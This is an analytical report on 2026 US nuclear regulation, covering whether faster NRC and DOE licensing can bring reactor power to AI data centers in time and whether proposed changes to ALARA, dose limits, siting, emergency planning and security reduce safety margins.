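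In *Flexing Muscle* (2005), Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer compared inspections at 63 privately operated American nuclear plants with the political spending of the companies that owned them. Companies that spent more followed the rules less closely, yet the NRC inspected them less. Their explanation is that political spending is a signal to a regulator that the company will fight back. Other differences between the companies might explain this pattern, but the data suggest that pressure can reduce scrutiny without an open threat like Domenici's.

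Commercial pressure on owners seems to have done less harm. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that earned more when their plants ran more. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared plants that changed hands with those that did not, using records of unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious violations and workers' radiation doses. Safety did not get worse after the sales, although many people had feared that the new owners would cut corners. Some measures improved, even though the plants produced more electricity. An unsafe plant often has to close for repairs, so an owner who wants more output also has reason to maintain it well.

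The NRC inspected both groups of plants in Hausman's study and could shut down any of them, so the study tested stronger incentives for owners under the same regulator. It did not test what happens when the regulator becomes less willing to order a shutdown, which matters for the current dispute. Davis-Besse and Fukushima are the closest evidence on that question. In both cases, officials who had been warned of a specific danger gave a company the extra time it asked for.

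## Whether faster licensing gets nuclear power to AI data centers in time

The NRC is speeding up its reviews partly to get power to AI data centers, so the value of faster reviews depends on when the reactors start up. Technology companies want much of the new power before 2030. By then, faster licensing can help them get somewhat more power from existing plants, but the NRC's review is a fairly small part of the wait for new reactors.

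### Demand to 2030

American data centers used 177 to 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to EPRI, a research institute funded mainly by electric utilities. It projects that they will use 380 to 790 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, depending on how many planned projects companies build and how quickly those reach full use. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so covering the increase with nuclear power alone would take roughly 25 to 75 such reactors.

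Forecasters disagree about how much electricity data centers use now, as well as how much they will use. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* projects 728 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is within EPRI's range, but its figure for 2025 is 366, about twice EPRI's figure for 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates that data centers could use 11.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. Walton's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects demand of about 118 gigawatts in 2030 and 207 in 2033. If data centers drew three quarters of that 118 gigawatts on average, they would use about 775 terawatt-hours a year, near the top of EPRI's range.

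Differences in method explain much of the spread between forecasts. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) says that forecasts based on grid connection requests come out too high compared with those based on hardware shipments. EPRI likewise treats announced capacity as a sign of what is in the pipeline, not as a forecast. So far, though, forecasters have mostly revised their numbers upward. BloombergNEF's projection for 2035 rose about 2.5 times in 15 months, to 194 gigawatts, according to *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026).

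The timing of this demand matters more for reactors than the total. Goldman Sachs estimates that another 52 gigawatts of data center capacity could open in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). The consulting firm ICF expects two of the largest American grids, PJM in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest and ERCOT in Texas, to have no spare capacity for growth after 2027. Howland's *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (2026) reports that ICF expects mostly solar power and batteries to fill the gap.

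### What the technology companies have bought

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have signed nuclear deals. The table lists the main ones as the companies announced them between 2024 and early 2026. An "uprate" is an increase in the output of a running reactor.

| Buyer | Source of power | Type | Megawatts | Promised date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Clinton, Illinois | Existing | 1,121 | 2027 |
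| Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Existing | 1,920 | In full by 2032 |
| Meta | Perry and Davis-Besse, Ohio | Existing | 2,176 | From late 2026 |
| Meta | Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley | Uprates | 433 | By 2034 |
| Microsoft | Three Mile Island 1, Pennsylvania | Restart | 835 | 2028, later moved up to 2027 |
| Google | Duane Arnold, Iowa | Restart | 615 | 2029 |
| Google | Kairos Power reactors | New | 500 | 2030 to 2035 |
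| Meta | Oklo reactors, Ohio | New | 1,200 | 2030 to 2034 |
| Meta | First two TerraPower reactors | New | 690 | 2032 |
| Amazon | X-energy's Cascade plant, Washington | New | 320, up to 960 | 2030s |

A little over half of this power comes from reactors that are already running. Buying their output can keep a plant open. The Clinton plant's owner planned to close it in 2017, before Illinois subsidized it. But these purchases add no new supply to the grid, and if a data center takes the electricity, other customers must get theirs elsewhere.

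Restarts and uprates can add power this decade. The two restarts in the table and a third, at the Palisades plant in Michigan, come to about 2.25 gigawatts. With the 2.4 gigawatts of uprates that owners plan by 2032, the total is less than 5 gigawatts, under a tenth of the data center capacity that Goldman Sachs thinks could open in 2028. The NRC has to approve restarts and uprates too, and quick decisions on them would probably add power soonest because the plants are already built.

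The new reactors are much further off. Kairos has had a construction permit for Hermes 2, its first plant under the Google deal, since 2024. TerraPower is building its first plant in Wyoming, but it will supply the local grid, and Meta's reactors would be later copies. Amazon has the right to buy the first 320 megawatts from Cascade, but Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026) found that the NRC still had no permit application for it at the end of November. Data center operators have signed conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts from small reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024, according to the news site Development Docket (2026). As Udinmwen points out, no small modular reactor operates commercially in the United States.

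### How much faster the NRC has become

The NRC has sped up licensing. By November 2026 it had issued three construction permits for advanced reactors that year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). TerraPower got the first in March, about two years after applying. In February the agency licensed X-energy's fuel factory three months ahead of schedule.

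Environmental reviews have changed the most. Full impact statements for past commercial plants took three to six years, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Clears Long Mott’s Environmental Review on a Faster Path*. TerraPower's took 18 months. The NRC's shorter assessment for Dow and X-energy's Long Mott plant in Texas took less than a year.

EO 14300 deserves some of the credit for the shorter review at Long Mott. When Dow and X-energy applied in March 2025, they expected the review to take up to 30 months. By June, a few weeks after the order, the NRC had set an 18-month schedule. According to Utility Dive, X-energy attributed this partly to the quality of its application and to talks with the agency going back to 2018. When the NRC issued the permit, X-energy's chief executive, Clay Sell, also credited reforms that Congress had ordered over the previous six years. The NRC did the review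 under Part 50, the oldest licensing route. X-energy told Power Magazine that the agency "is not the impediment to the success that some have viewed it to be".

### Four reactors at zero power

DOE moved even faster than the NRC. Four reactors it had authorized under its rewritten safety directives reached criticality by July 4, 2026. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was first, in early June, followed later that month by Valar Atomics' Ward 250. Deployable Energy's Unity reached criticality on July 1, and Aalo Atomics' test reactor at Idaho National Laboratory did so 20 minutes after midnight on July 4, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). The goal had been three reactors, and the Reactor Pilot Program itself produced exactly that number, since Deployable belonged to a separate DOE program, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad.

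All four were at zero power, meaning that the fuel sustained a chain reaction but the reactor did not reach its operating temperature and no coolant had to carry heat away (World Nuclear News, *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*, 2026). Such a test is useful because the company has to obtain fuel, load it correctly and control the reaction, and its engineers can check their physics calculations against a real core. Aalo built its test reactor in less than eight months, which is good evidence that an American start-up can build a small nuclear facility quickly.

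A zero-power test provides little evidence about how the fuel, metal and coolant behave when hot, or whether the plant can run for months without trouble. It also leaves out the main hazard, the heat that a reactor keeps producing after it shuts down from full power, because a reactor produces almost no such heat after a zero-power test.

Aalo has the most specific plan for what comes next. DOE announced that "Aalo-X" had reached criticality, but American Nuclear Society's *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026) describes the test reactor as a zero-power version of Aalo-X. The company is building a second reactor to generate 10 megawatts and power a data center on the site in 2027. It has chosen a turbine supplier but still has to finish the plant, start the reactor, raise its power in steps and show that it can keep running.

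Even if all that goes well, 10 megawatts is small compared with the 100 to 1,000 megawatts that EPRI estimates a single large data center needs. Aalo wants to sell 50-megawatt plants assembled from several reactors, which will need NRC licenses. The rule the NRC finalized in October lets Aalo cite its DOE authorization, which should shorten the NRC's review but does not replace it. The other three companies also have to get from a chain reaction to useful heat and then to electricity. Valar's Ward 250 is designed for 5 megawatts.

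### One plant from application to first power

Long Mott has gone through most of a permit review under the new deadlines, and the review's dates are public. The project's four reactors would mainly make steam for Dow's chemical plant at Seadrift and send spare electricity to the grid. It is not an AI project, but Amazon plans to use the same reactor design at Cascade.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| First talks between X-energy and the NRC | 2018 |
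| Application for a construction permit | March 31, 2025 |
| NRC announces it has accepted the application | May 13, 2025 |
| Final safety evaluation | October 30, 2026 |
| Construction permit | November 9, 2026 |
| Dow's preliminary investment decision | 2027 |
| Dow's final investment decision | 2028 or later |
| Construction starts | Later this decade |
| Operating license | No date announced |
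| First power | 2031 or 2032 |

The NRC issued the permit a little over 19 months after the companies applied and just under 18 months after it announced that it had accepted the application. It dismissed a challenge from a local environmental group, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Feds Greenlight Construction of Advanced Nuclear Reactors in Texas* (2026). The permit came about 11 months earlier than the companies had expected when they applied.

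Dow has not decided to build the plant. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow will consider a preliminary decision in 2027 and could start construction late in the decade. In June 2025 the company told Utility Dive not to expect a final decision before 2028. A Dow official quoted by Power Magazine gave the dates for first power. Dow and X-energy also have to apply for an operating license.

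If the plant first produces power at the end of 2031, that will be 81 months after the application. The permit review took 19 of those months, or 24 percent, and halving it would have saved less than ten months. The order allows up to another 18 months for the operating license review. Together the two reviews would take up to 37 months, or 46 percent of the total, and halving them would save at most about a year and a half. That estimate assumes no other work happens during the reviews, but the NRC can review the operating license while Dow builds the plant, so the actual saving could be smaller.

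Faster licensing could save almost no time. If Dow waits until 2028 to decide, it will have held the permit for more than a year before committing to build. A permit issued ten months sooner would only have lengthened that wait, unless it led Dow to decide sooner. The companies can use the wait to finish the design and arrange for parts, but they could have done much of that without a permit.

Supporters of faster licensing could fairly object that the review began long before the application and that, counting from 2018, dealings with the NRC would fill more than half of the project's life. But X-energy was also designing the reactor and developing its fuel in those years, and the project has been delayed for other reasons too. DOE chose X-energy's design for a demonstration program in 2020, hoping for operation in 2027 or 2028, and in 2023 the project moved from Washington State to Texas.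 When the companies applied for a permit in 2025, they expected the plant to start up "early next decade", according to the American Nuclear Society's *X-energy, Dow apply to build an advanced reactor project in Texas*.

Data centers take much less time to build than nuclear plants. The International Energy Agency has estimated that a data center can be running in two to three years. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI said it had turned an empty factory in Memphis into a working AI data center in 122 days. A data center begun on the day Long Mott got its permit could open by the end of 2029, at least two years before Long Mott first produces power. If Cascade's developers applied in early 2027 and took the same 81 months, their plant would produce power in late 2033. Halving the permit review would move that to around the start of 2033.

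X-energy expects later plants to beat Long Mott's schedule because the NRC has already reviewed the design. This is plausible, since the NRC reviewed Hermes 2 faster than Hermes 1 for the same reason. Licensing speed should therefore matter more in the mid-2030s, when companies may be ordering copies of working reactors, than it does for the data centers now under construction.

### Fuel, parts, workers and money

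The first limit outside the NRC is fuel. X-energy's reactor needs high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is more concentrated than the fuel in today's plants. Civilian supplies are scarce in the United States, and a ban on Russian imports is cutting off a key source. In December 2022 TerraPower, which also uses HALEU, delayed its Wyoming plant by at least two years because HALEU was scarce, a delay longer than Long Mott's whole permit review.

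DOE has promised X-energy uranium for Long Mott's first fuel loads, and the company has since signed long-term enrichment contracts. Its Tennessee factory, which will turn the uranium into fuel, was due to start operating in 2027. The factory can supply up to 11 reactors, according to EnergyTech's *Awaiting NRC Approval, SMR Designer X-energy Starts Construction*. Long Mott and a full-size Cascade would need fuel for 16, and Canary Media's *With federal funding windfall, X-energy advances small nuclear reactor* reports that the company wants to build as many as 144. Aalo avoids the HALEU problem by using ordinary low-enriched uranium.

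Developers also have to order large components years ahead. X-energy has reserved parts for 16 reactors with Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean manufacturer. Skilled workers are harder to secure in advance. Inexperienced crews were one cause of the delays at Vogtle, and companies building new reactors will have to compete with data center builders for electricians and pipefitters.

Even a licensed plant needs someone to pay for it. Dow has said that it will build Long Mott only if the plant meets its financial targets and the energy, after subsidies, costs no more than energy from other clean and reliable sources. Supporters of the new deadlines say that predictable licensing makes reactors easier to finance. Investors dislike projects that could sit in review for an unknown number of years while costs rise. X-energy told Power Magazine that the regulatory process had historically been "a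 significant risk and concern" and that efficient licensing could minimize that risk.

Investors' behavior is consistent with this. Five months after the NRC published its 18-month schedule, X-energy raised about $700 million, and in April 2026 it raised another $1 billion by going public. But Amazon had already led a $500 million funding round for the company in 2024, before the order. Investing in a reactor designer is also different from financing a power plant. Dow has the permit but says it is still weighing "competitiveness, execution readiness, and capital affordability".

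TerraPower's Wyoming plant supports the reply better. The company started non-nuclear work on the site in June 2024, got its permit in early March 2026 and began building the plant in April, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). TerraPower was evidently ready to build and waiting for the NRC's permit. The agency finished its review nine months early, which probably let construction start about nine months sooner.

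The next few permits will show whether TerraPower or Dow is the more typical case. If most companies start building within weeks of getting a permit, the NRC was holding them up, and shortening its reviews further would bring power sooner. If they wait a year or more for money, fuel or a customer, shorter reviews would not bring power sooner. Dow's decision and Cascade's application should provide some evidence by 2028. Uprates could provide it earlier if the NRC published how long each one waited for approval and how long the owner then took to deliver the extra power.

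## Whether the new rules reduce the margin of safety

The government is speeding up reactor reviews, which does not by itself make a reactor less safe, but it is also changing what companies must do to protect workers and the public. The margin of safety is the gap between the conditions people and equipment normally experience and the point at which harm becomes likely. Regulators maintain it with numerical limits and with duties to plan, test and do better than the limits. The 2026 changes leave the main dose limits alone but loosen many of the duties. DOE's changes are already in force, but most of the NRC's were still proposals or drafts in early December.

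### The dispute over low doses

Regulators measure radiation doses in rem, or in thousandths of a rem, called millirem. Radiation damages tissue directly only at very high doses, above a threshold. It can also cause cancer years later, and a higher dose raises the chance of cancer but not its severity.

The evidence that high doses cause cancer is strong, and much of it comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. Below about 10 rem, any effect becomes hard to distinguish from the ordinary cancer rate. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers. By a standard estimate, receiving 100 millirem every year for 70 years would raise that to 20.35 percent. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would have to follow two groups of about 200,000 people each until they died. The groups would also have to match closely in smoking, diet and other habits.

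The linear no-threshold model (LNT) fills this gap by extending a straight line from high doses down to zero, so half the dose carries half the risk. Critics point out that cells can repair damaged DNA, and some believe that low doses are good for people, an idea called hormesis. In 2015 three petitions asked the NRC to abandon LNT, partly on those grounds, and the agency rejected them in 2021.

EO 14300 called the linear no-threshold model "flawed" and told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC kept the model in its July 2026 radiation proposal, a decision relevant to judging its independence. It found no scientific consensus on a safe threshold and no ready-to-use alternative. It also cited a 2020 analysis concluding that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. The annual limit for workers is 5 rem, so even with such a threshold, a dose at that limit would not be harmless.

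Two large studies of radiation workers, the International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study, have so far found that the risk of some cancers rises in a straight line with dose, even at low doses. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) quotes Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, who faults the NRC for not acknowledging key studies that support the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. The risk from a few dozen millirem could still be zero, but LNT's critics have not shown that it is, and LNT remains the best-supported basis for setting rules.

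### From ALARA to a "graded approach"

Since the 1970s, the ALARA rule has required companies to keep doses below the legal limits wherever that is reasonable. The NRC now proposes to remove the term from its regulations and require a "graded approach to dose management", in which a company must take set steps when expected doses pass certain levels. At 100 millirem a year, for example, it must train the worker, and at 500 it must monitor that worker's dose. Existing rules already require both, but the proposal would end a company's general duty to look for reasonable reductions between those levels.

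A cost test would partly replace that duty. Under planned NRC guidance, a company could decline any protective measure that costs more than $5,200 for each person-rem it avoids. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. At the usual estimate of cancer risk, $5,200 per person-rem is about $10 million for each cancer death prevented.

The proposal would change several other radiation rules too.

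| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Doses below the limits | ALARA | Graded approach, with a cost test |
| Worker limit | 5 rem a year | 5 rem a year, or up to 10 in a planned case if the five-year total stays within 25 |
| Public limit | 100 millirem a year | 100 millirem a year |
| Exceptions to the public limit | Up to 500 millirem a year | No fixed maximum, decided case by case |
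| Public dose from one hour outside the site | 2 millirem | No hourly limit |
| Target for radioactive releases | 10 millirem a year | 25 millirem a year |

The NRC wants to drop ALARA because it says people have applied it "without a reasonable stopping point". Companies vary widely in what they spend to avoid a person-rem, and most spend far more than $5,200. Nieh argues that designers of new reactors are trying to "hit a moving target" when they decide how much shielding is reasonable, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The proposal also cites global competition in artificial intelligence as a reason for urgent action.

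Some health physicists accept part of this argument. Bahadori approves of ALARA in principle but thinks people have "consistently misinterpreted" it. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University favors the graded approach but thinks companies should have to start monitoring a worker's dose at 100 millirem a year instead of 500. She also doubts the new system will remove subjective judgment.

In its proposal, the NRC acknowledges that workers' doses rarely approach even small fractions of the limits, and credits companies' efforts to manage doses, which are mostly based on ALARA. Nieh's main assurance, that the dose limits "remain unchanged", therefore doesn't address what has kept doses low. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), written for a group of former federal environmental officials, calls the NRC's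 changes "deeply flawed" and recommends that the agency redo or abandon them.

The NRC replies that companies could keep their existing programs, which would comply with the new rule. That is a good answer for plants already running, which have their shielding in place and decades of established practice, but a weaker one for new reactors, where Nieh expects the rule to make the most difference. A company that builds thinner shielding cannot easily thicken it later. The public also had to comment on the proposal without the NRC's guidance on the cost test, which the agency plans to issue after it finishes the rule.

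Bahadori warns that even the $9.5 million a year the NRC expects the industry to save could disappear if workers demanded higher pay for slightly higher doses. The America First Policy Institute backs the change in its *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits* (2026) and also asks the NRC to reconsider the dose limits and LNT. The NRC took comments until August 31.

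### Doses above the limits

The NRC already lets companies plan doses of up to twice the annual worker limit in exceptional cases. No company has used this option since it began in 1991. The agency attributes this to the paperwork, which includes a check of the worker's lifetime dose. Under the proposal, a worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year if the total for that year and the previous four stayed within 25 rem. The company would have to approve the dose in writing beforehand and tell the worker about the risks. Minors and workers who have declared a pregnancy could not take part.

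The NRC argues that to keep each worker under 5 rem a year, a company doing maintenance must currently spread the work among more people or add shielding, which can cost more than the reduced risk is worth. The long-run maximum would stay the same, since 25 rem in five years averages 5 a year. But that average is two and a half times what the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends, which is an average of 2 rem a year with no single year above 5.

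Martinez argues that the NRC should not extend the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime dose. She also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses, which would make consent less voluntary. The NRC could address the first concern by keeping the lifetime check from the existing option.

The changes to the rules on public exposure have attracted less attention. The current rule allows exceptions of up to 500 millirem a year, and the NRC wrote it for facilities that already existed in 1991. The proposal would open exceptions to any company and remove the maximum. An applicant would have to explain why it needed a higher limit and why the public would still be safe, and the NRC expects to limit most approvals to short periods or small populations.

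Companies could also ask for a higher limit for visitors and others inside the site boundary who do not work with radiation. If a reactor shared its site with a data center, the data center's staff might fall into this group. The NRC justifies the higher limit on the grounds that members of the public usually spend little time on such sites, but that would not be true of people who worked there every day.

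The NRC says that the new target for radioactive releases, 25 millirem a year, would still leave an ample margin of safety. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once studied air emissions from 412 facilities and found that none gave anyone more than 10 millirem a year and most gave nobody more than 1. Existing facilities therefore seem to have little need for the higher target, and new designs more to gain from it. A plant that exceeded 25 millirem could propose its own higher target, below 100, if reducing its releases would cost too much. The EPA also has a role, because the Clean Air Act lets it leave these air emissions to the NRC only if the NRC's rules protect the public with an ample margin of safety.

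### The cancer risk at each limit

The NRC's proposal uses a risk coefficient of 5 in 10,000 per rem, meaning that if 10,000 people each received one rem, about five would be expected to die of cancer as a result. The added risk is the dose multiplied by that coefficient. One year's exposure at the public limit of 0.1 rem adds a risk of 0.005 percent, or 1 in 20,000. Over 70 years, the dose adds up to 7 rem and the risk to 0.35 percent.

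| Annual dose | Who might receive it | Added risk of fatal cancer from one year | Added risk if repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millirem | Neighbors of most nuclear facilities, at most | 1 in 2 million | 0.0035% over 70 years |
| 25 millirem | Neighbors, at the proposed target for releases | 1 in 80,000 | 0.09% over 70 years |
| 100 millirem | The public, at the legal limit | 1 in 20,000 | 0.35% over 70 years |
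| 500 millirem | The public, at a limit DOE considered | 1 in 4,000 | 1.75% over 70 years |
| About 100 millirem | A typical plant worker with a measurable dose | 1 in 20,000 | 0.2% over 40 years |
| 5 rem | A worker, at the legal limit | 1 in 400 | 10% over 40 years |
| 10 rem | A worker, at twice the limit | 1 in 200 | Not allowed every year |

These figures depend on LNT being correct. They also don't account for children being more sensitive to radiation than adults. For comparison, Americans receive about 310 millirem a year from natural sources.

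The table shows why it matters whether actual doses stay at current levels. Receiving the full 5 rem every year for 40 years would add 10 percentage points to a worker's ordinary 20 percent risk of dying of cancer. Typical workers receive about a fiftieth of that dose. If their doses doubled after ALARA ended, they would still be well within the limits, but their added risk would double too. For people living near a plant, the risk would remain tiny unless the NRC granted large exceptions.

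DOE considered going further by setting a public dose limit of 500 millirem a year for the reactors it authorizes. A July 2025 report from its Idaho National Laboratory, written partly with the help of AI, recommended ending ALARA and raising the dose limits for workers and the public.

DOE thought Valar Atomics could save $1 million to $2 million per reactor on shielding. Under the NRC's own cost test, which values each person-rem avoided at $5,200, that shielding is worth buying if it avoids roughly 190 to 385 person-rem. Between 12 and 24 people would together receive that dose if each took an extra 400 millirem a year, the difference between the two limits, for 40 years. A remote reactor might never expose that many people to such doses, but one beside a data center or a factory could. DOE would therefore need to know who works and lives nearby before it could call the shielding wasteful.

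### Which accidents a plant must withstand

The other large proposal of July 2026 deals with reactor licensing, oversight and siting. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) covers 17 of its provisions and reports that the proposal could save the industry and the NRC up to $1.86 billion. Some provisions, such as letting a company keep an approved site in reserve indefinitely, would have little effect on safety. Others would change how engineers decide what a plant must withstand.

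Designers have to show that a reactor can survive a set of possible accidents, called design basis events, using its most reliable equipment. According to Patel, the NRC would define these events so that safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks", and would set numerical thresholds in its guidance. The agency's reason is that the current approach was built around water-cooled reactors and fits other designs poorly. Designers would still have to address rarer events, but not always with the most heavily regulated equipment.

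An event may look too unlikely to count because someone has underestimated its probability. A numerical threshold would not have helped at Fukushima if the plant's owner had been allowed to choose a low probability for the wave its engineers had estimated. Clear thresholds make decisions more consistent, but they also make safety depend more on the NRC's ability to challenge a company's estimates.

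The proposal would also change how companies modify running plants. At present, a company needs NRC approval for a modification that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident. The change would let it use a computer model of the plant's risks to show that the increase is minimal. One measure is core damage frequency, the estimated chance per reactor per year of an accident that damages the fuel.

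Such models can separate important changes from trivial ones better than a fixed list can. But a model includes only the failures its developers thought of, and nobody at Davis-Besse had thought of a hole in the reactor's lid. The NRC says the models would supplement its existing analysis, and that companies would still have to consider backup systems and safety margins.

The proposal would also offer companies more flexible quality assurance rules, under which the NRC could stop overseeing some suppliers. The new rules would borrow methods from other industries, and the agency hopes they will make it easier to build many copies of a reactor. At Vogtle, large shares of some components failed their tests, so the safety of this change depends on which suppliers the NRC stops overseeing.

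Renewed licenses could last 40 years instead of 20. The NRC says that companies have been finding and fixing aging problems in time, and Nieh has said that the rule would eventually open a path to 100 years of operation. With longer terms, the NRC and the public would have fewer chances to review a plant's aging programs as a whole. Inspections would continue between renewals, and the agency could still order repairs.

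### Reactors closer to cities and smaller emergency zones

For decades the NRC and its predecessor steered reactors away from densely populated areas, so that an accident would endanger fewer people. The proposal keeps that preference but would allow a reactor in a more populated area if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. It would also allow less detailed site studies for lower-risk reactors.

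Supporters argue that a small reactor contains less radioactive material and should not have to meet rules written for a large one. That is a good reason for scaling the rules to a reactor's size, as long as the NRC counts all the reactors on a site together. The phrase "societal benefits" is more troubling. Guerra and Khlaaf warned that officials could justify much more risk by counting victory in an AI race as a benefit, and the siting rule would give them an opportunity to do so. The NRC could reduce this danger by specifying in advance which benefits count.

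Emergency planning would change in a similar way. Large plants still have the ten-mile planning zone that followed Three Mile Island. In 2023 the NRC let operators of small and new types of reactors size this zone according to the doses an accident might cause. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023), also requires drills and an analysis of hazards from neighboring facilities. The 2026 proposal would extend this option to every reactor, including the largest.

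The NRC wants protective actions to do "more benefit than harm", and evacuations can do harm. Nearly all of the deaths that Our World in Data attributes to Fukushima resulted from the evacuation. But Japan ordered people within about 12 miles of the plant to leave, so a plan covering a much smaller area would have left officials to improvise.

Lyman argued for broad planning when he criticized an earlier rule for advanced reactors. In remarks carried by Common Dreams, he called a "robust and workable emergency plan" the key to limiting deaths and suffering. The NRC replies that officials could still extend their response beyond the planned zone. However, they would have to do so without the sirens, agreements and practice that a planned zone provides. The case for a smaller zone is strongest for microreactors and weakest for existing large plants, which are no less dangerous than before.

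NRC staff have separately drafted a plan to cut the time inspectors spend on emergency preparedness by 56 percent. The new planning rules would replace detailed requirements with a duty to perform well in drills and exercises, and somebody has to check whether companies do. Supporters of the cut can argue that most plants have run these programs well for decades, but it would be safer for the NRC to see how plants perform under the new rules before cutting inspections.

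### Security

The security proposal also moves from detailed requirements toward performance-based ones. Current rules, for example, require at least ten armed responders at a large plant. The proposal would give companies more freedom to choose how to stop an attack. The NRC says this would reflect modern threats and suit reactors that are small, buried or hard to damage.

Lyman argues that the changes would save owners money at the expense of security. Whether he is right depends mainly on testing. A plant with fewer guards and better barriers might be harder to attack, and mock attacks are the best way to find out. A good record does not prove that a plant is secure, because attackers look for weaknesses and may wait years before using one.

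### DOE's safety orders

DOE rewrote its safety orders for test reactors before any of these NRC proposals appeared, and with far less public involvement. NPR reported in January 2026 that the rewrite covered more than a dozen orders and removed about two-thirds of the text, including much of the detail on security. It also ended the requirement to assign a specific engineer to each vital safety system and raised the radiation dose to a worker that triggers an official accident investigation.

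The Associated Press report *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) confirms that DOE had already stopped using ALARA when the NRC was still asking for comments.

Shortening the orders does not necessarily reduce safety, because DOE wrote many of the old ones for large national laboratories and weapons sites, and a small company testing a small reactor may not need all of them. Lyman's complaint that the new orders leave too much to the companies' discretion is most serious for companies that have never run a reactor. DOE also wrote the new orders in private, so outside experts could not point out mistakes before the department started using the orders.

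The zero-power tests of summer 2026 posed little immediate danger. The orders will matter more when companies run these reactors at full power.

The orders could also affect commercial reactors, because the NRC's October rule lets companies cite DOE's authorizations. The NRC received 136 comments on the rule and responded by clarifying that applicants remain responsible for meeting every NRC requirement, Newsroom America reports. This protects the public only if NRC reviewers examine the evidence behind DOE's approval rather than treating the approval as proof.

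### Coated fuel in place of a containment building

The four reactors planned at Long Mott would have no conventional containment building, the thick, sealed structure that surrounds most American reactors. X-energy instead relies on the fuel to hold radioactive material in. Each grain of uranium, about the size of a poppy seed, has several coatings of carbon and ceramic. Thousands of these grains sit inside a graphite ball about the size of a billiard ball, and helium carries the heat away.

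The NRC calls this "functional containment", meaning a set of barriers that together keep releases within limits. Its commissioners accepted the idea in 2018, so Long Mott's design did not result from the 2025 order. The July licensing proposal would make this approach easier to use by removing language that assumes a conventional building.

Advocates of coated fuel argue that it prevents the accident a containment building is meant to contain. The core produces little heat for its size and can cool down without pumps. In tests at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers heated irradiated fuel to 1,600 degrees Celsius for hundreds of hours, and very few coatings failed. A heavy containment building would greatly increase the cost of a small reactor.

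Lyman has long objected that this makes safety depend on nearly perfect manufacturing. If many coatings were defective, or air or water got into a hot core, there would be no strong building like the one at Three Mile Island to stop the release.

The AVR, an early German reactor of this general type that ran from 1967 to 1988, shows that the concern is reasonable. Its fuel got much hotter than engineers had calculated, and radioactive material contaminated its cooling system, as the chemist Rainer Moormann reported in a 2008 study. Manufacturers have improved the fuel since then, and the accident did not injure the public. But temperatures inside a bed of moving fuel balls are still hard to measure.

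Test results apply to Long Mott only if X-energy's factory in Tennessee makes fuel as good as the fuel researchers tested. The factory was not due to start until 2027, after the NRC had issued the construction permit. The agency can still require evidence about factory-made fuel before it grants an operating license. By then Dow would have built much of the plant, and adding a containment building would be extremely expensive.

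### Why a clean record would prove little

If the new rules made reactors less safe, years might pass before an accident revealed it. If each of the country's roughly 94 reactors had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, the level the NRC sets as a goal, the country would average 0.0094 accidents a year, or about one per century.

If the risk rose tenfold, the country would expect 0.094 accidents a year, or about one per decade. The chance of seeing none in ten years would be about 39 percent (*e* to the power of −0.94), compared with 91 percent without the increase. Someone who initially thought a tenfold increase was as likely as not should still put its probability at about 30 percent after ten years without an accident.

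If the risk of core damage had risen tenfold, the country's reactors would still have a 5 percent chance of running for about 32 years without any. If the risk had only doubled, they would have the same chance of running for about 160 years. The calculation assumes that accidents happen independently and that all reactors are equally safe, neither of which is quite true. If today's plants are safer than the NRC's goal, as most of their owners' estimates suggest, a record without core damage would be even less informative.

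New reactors will provide even less evidence because there will be so few. If ten new reactors each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage every year, ten times the NRC's goal, there would still be a 90 percent chance that none would have an accident in a decade. Supporters of the reforms could easily mistake that record for success.

Smaller problems happen more often than accidents and would give earlier warning. The NRC already estimates how close serious equipment failures came to damaging a reactor core, as it did for Davis-Besse. A rise in the number or severity of these near-accidents could reveal a problem within a few years. So could more unplanned shutdowns, more failures of backup equipment, or worse results in emergency drills and mock attacks. Inspections would have to stay as frequent and thorough as before, though, because fewer inspections also lead to fewer reported violations.

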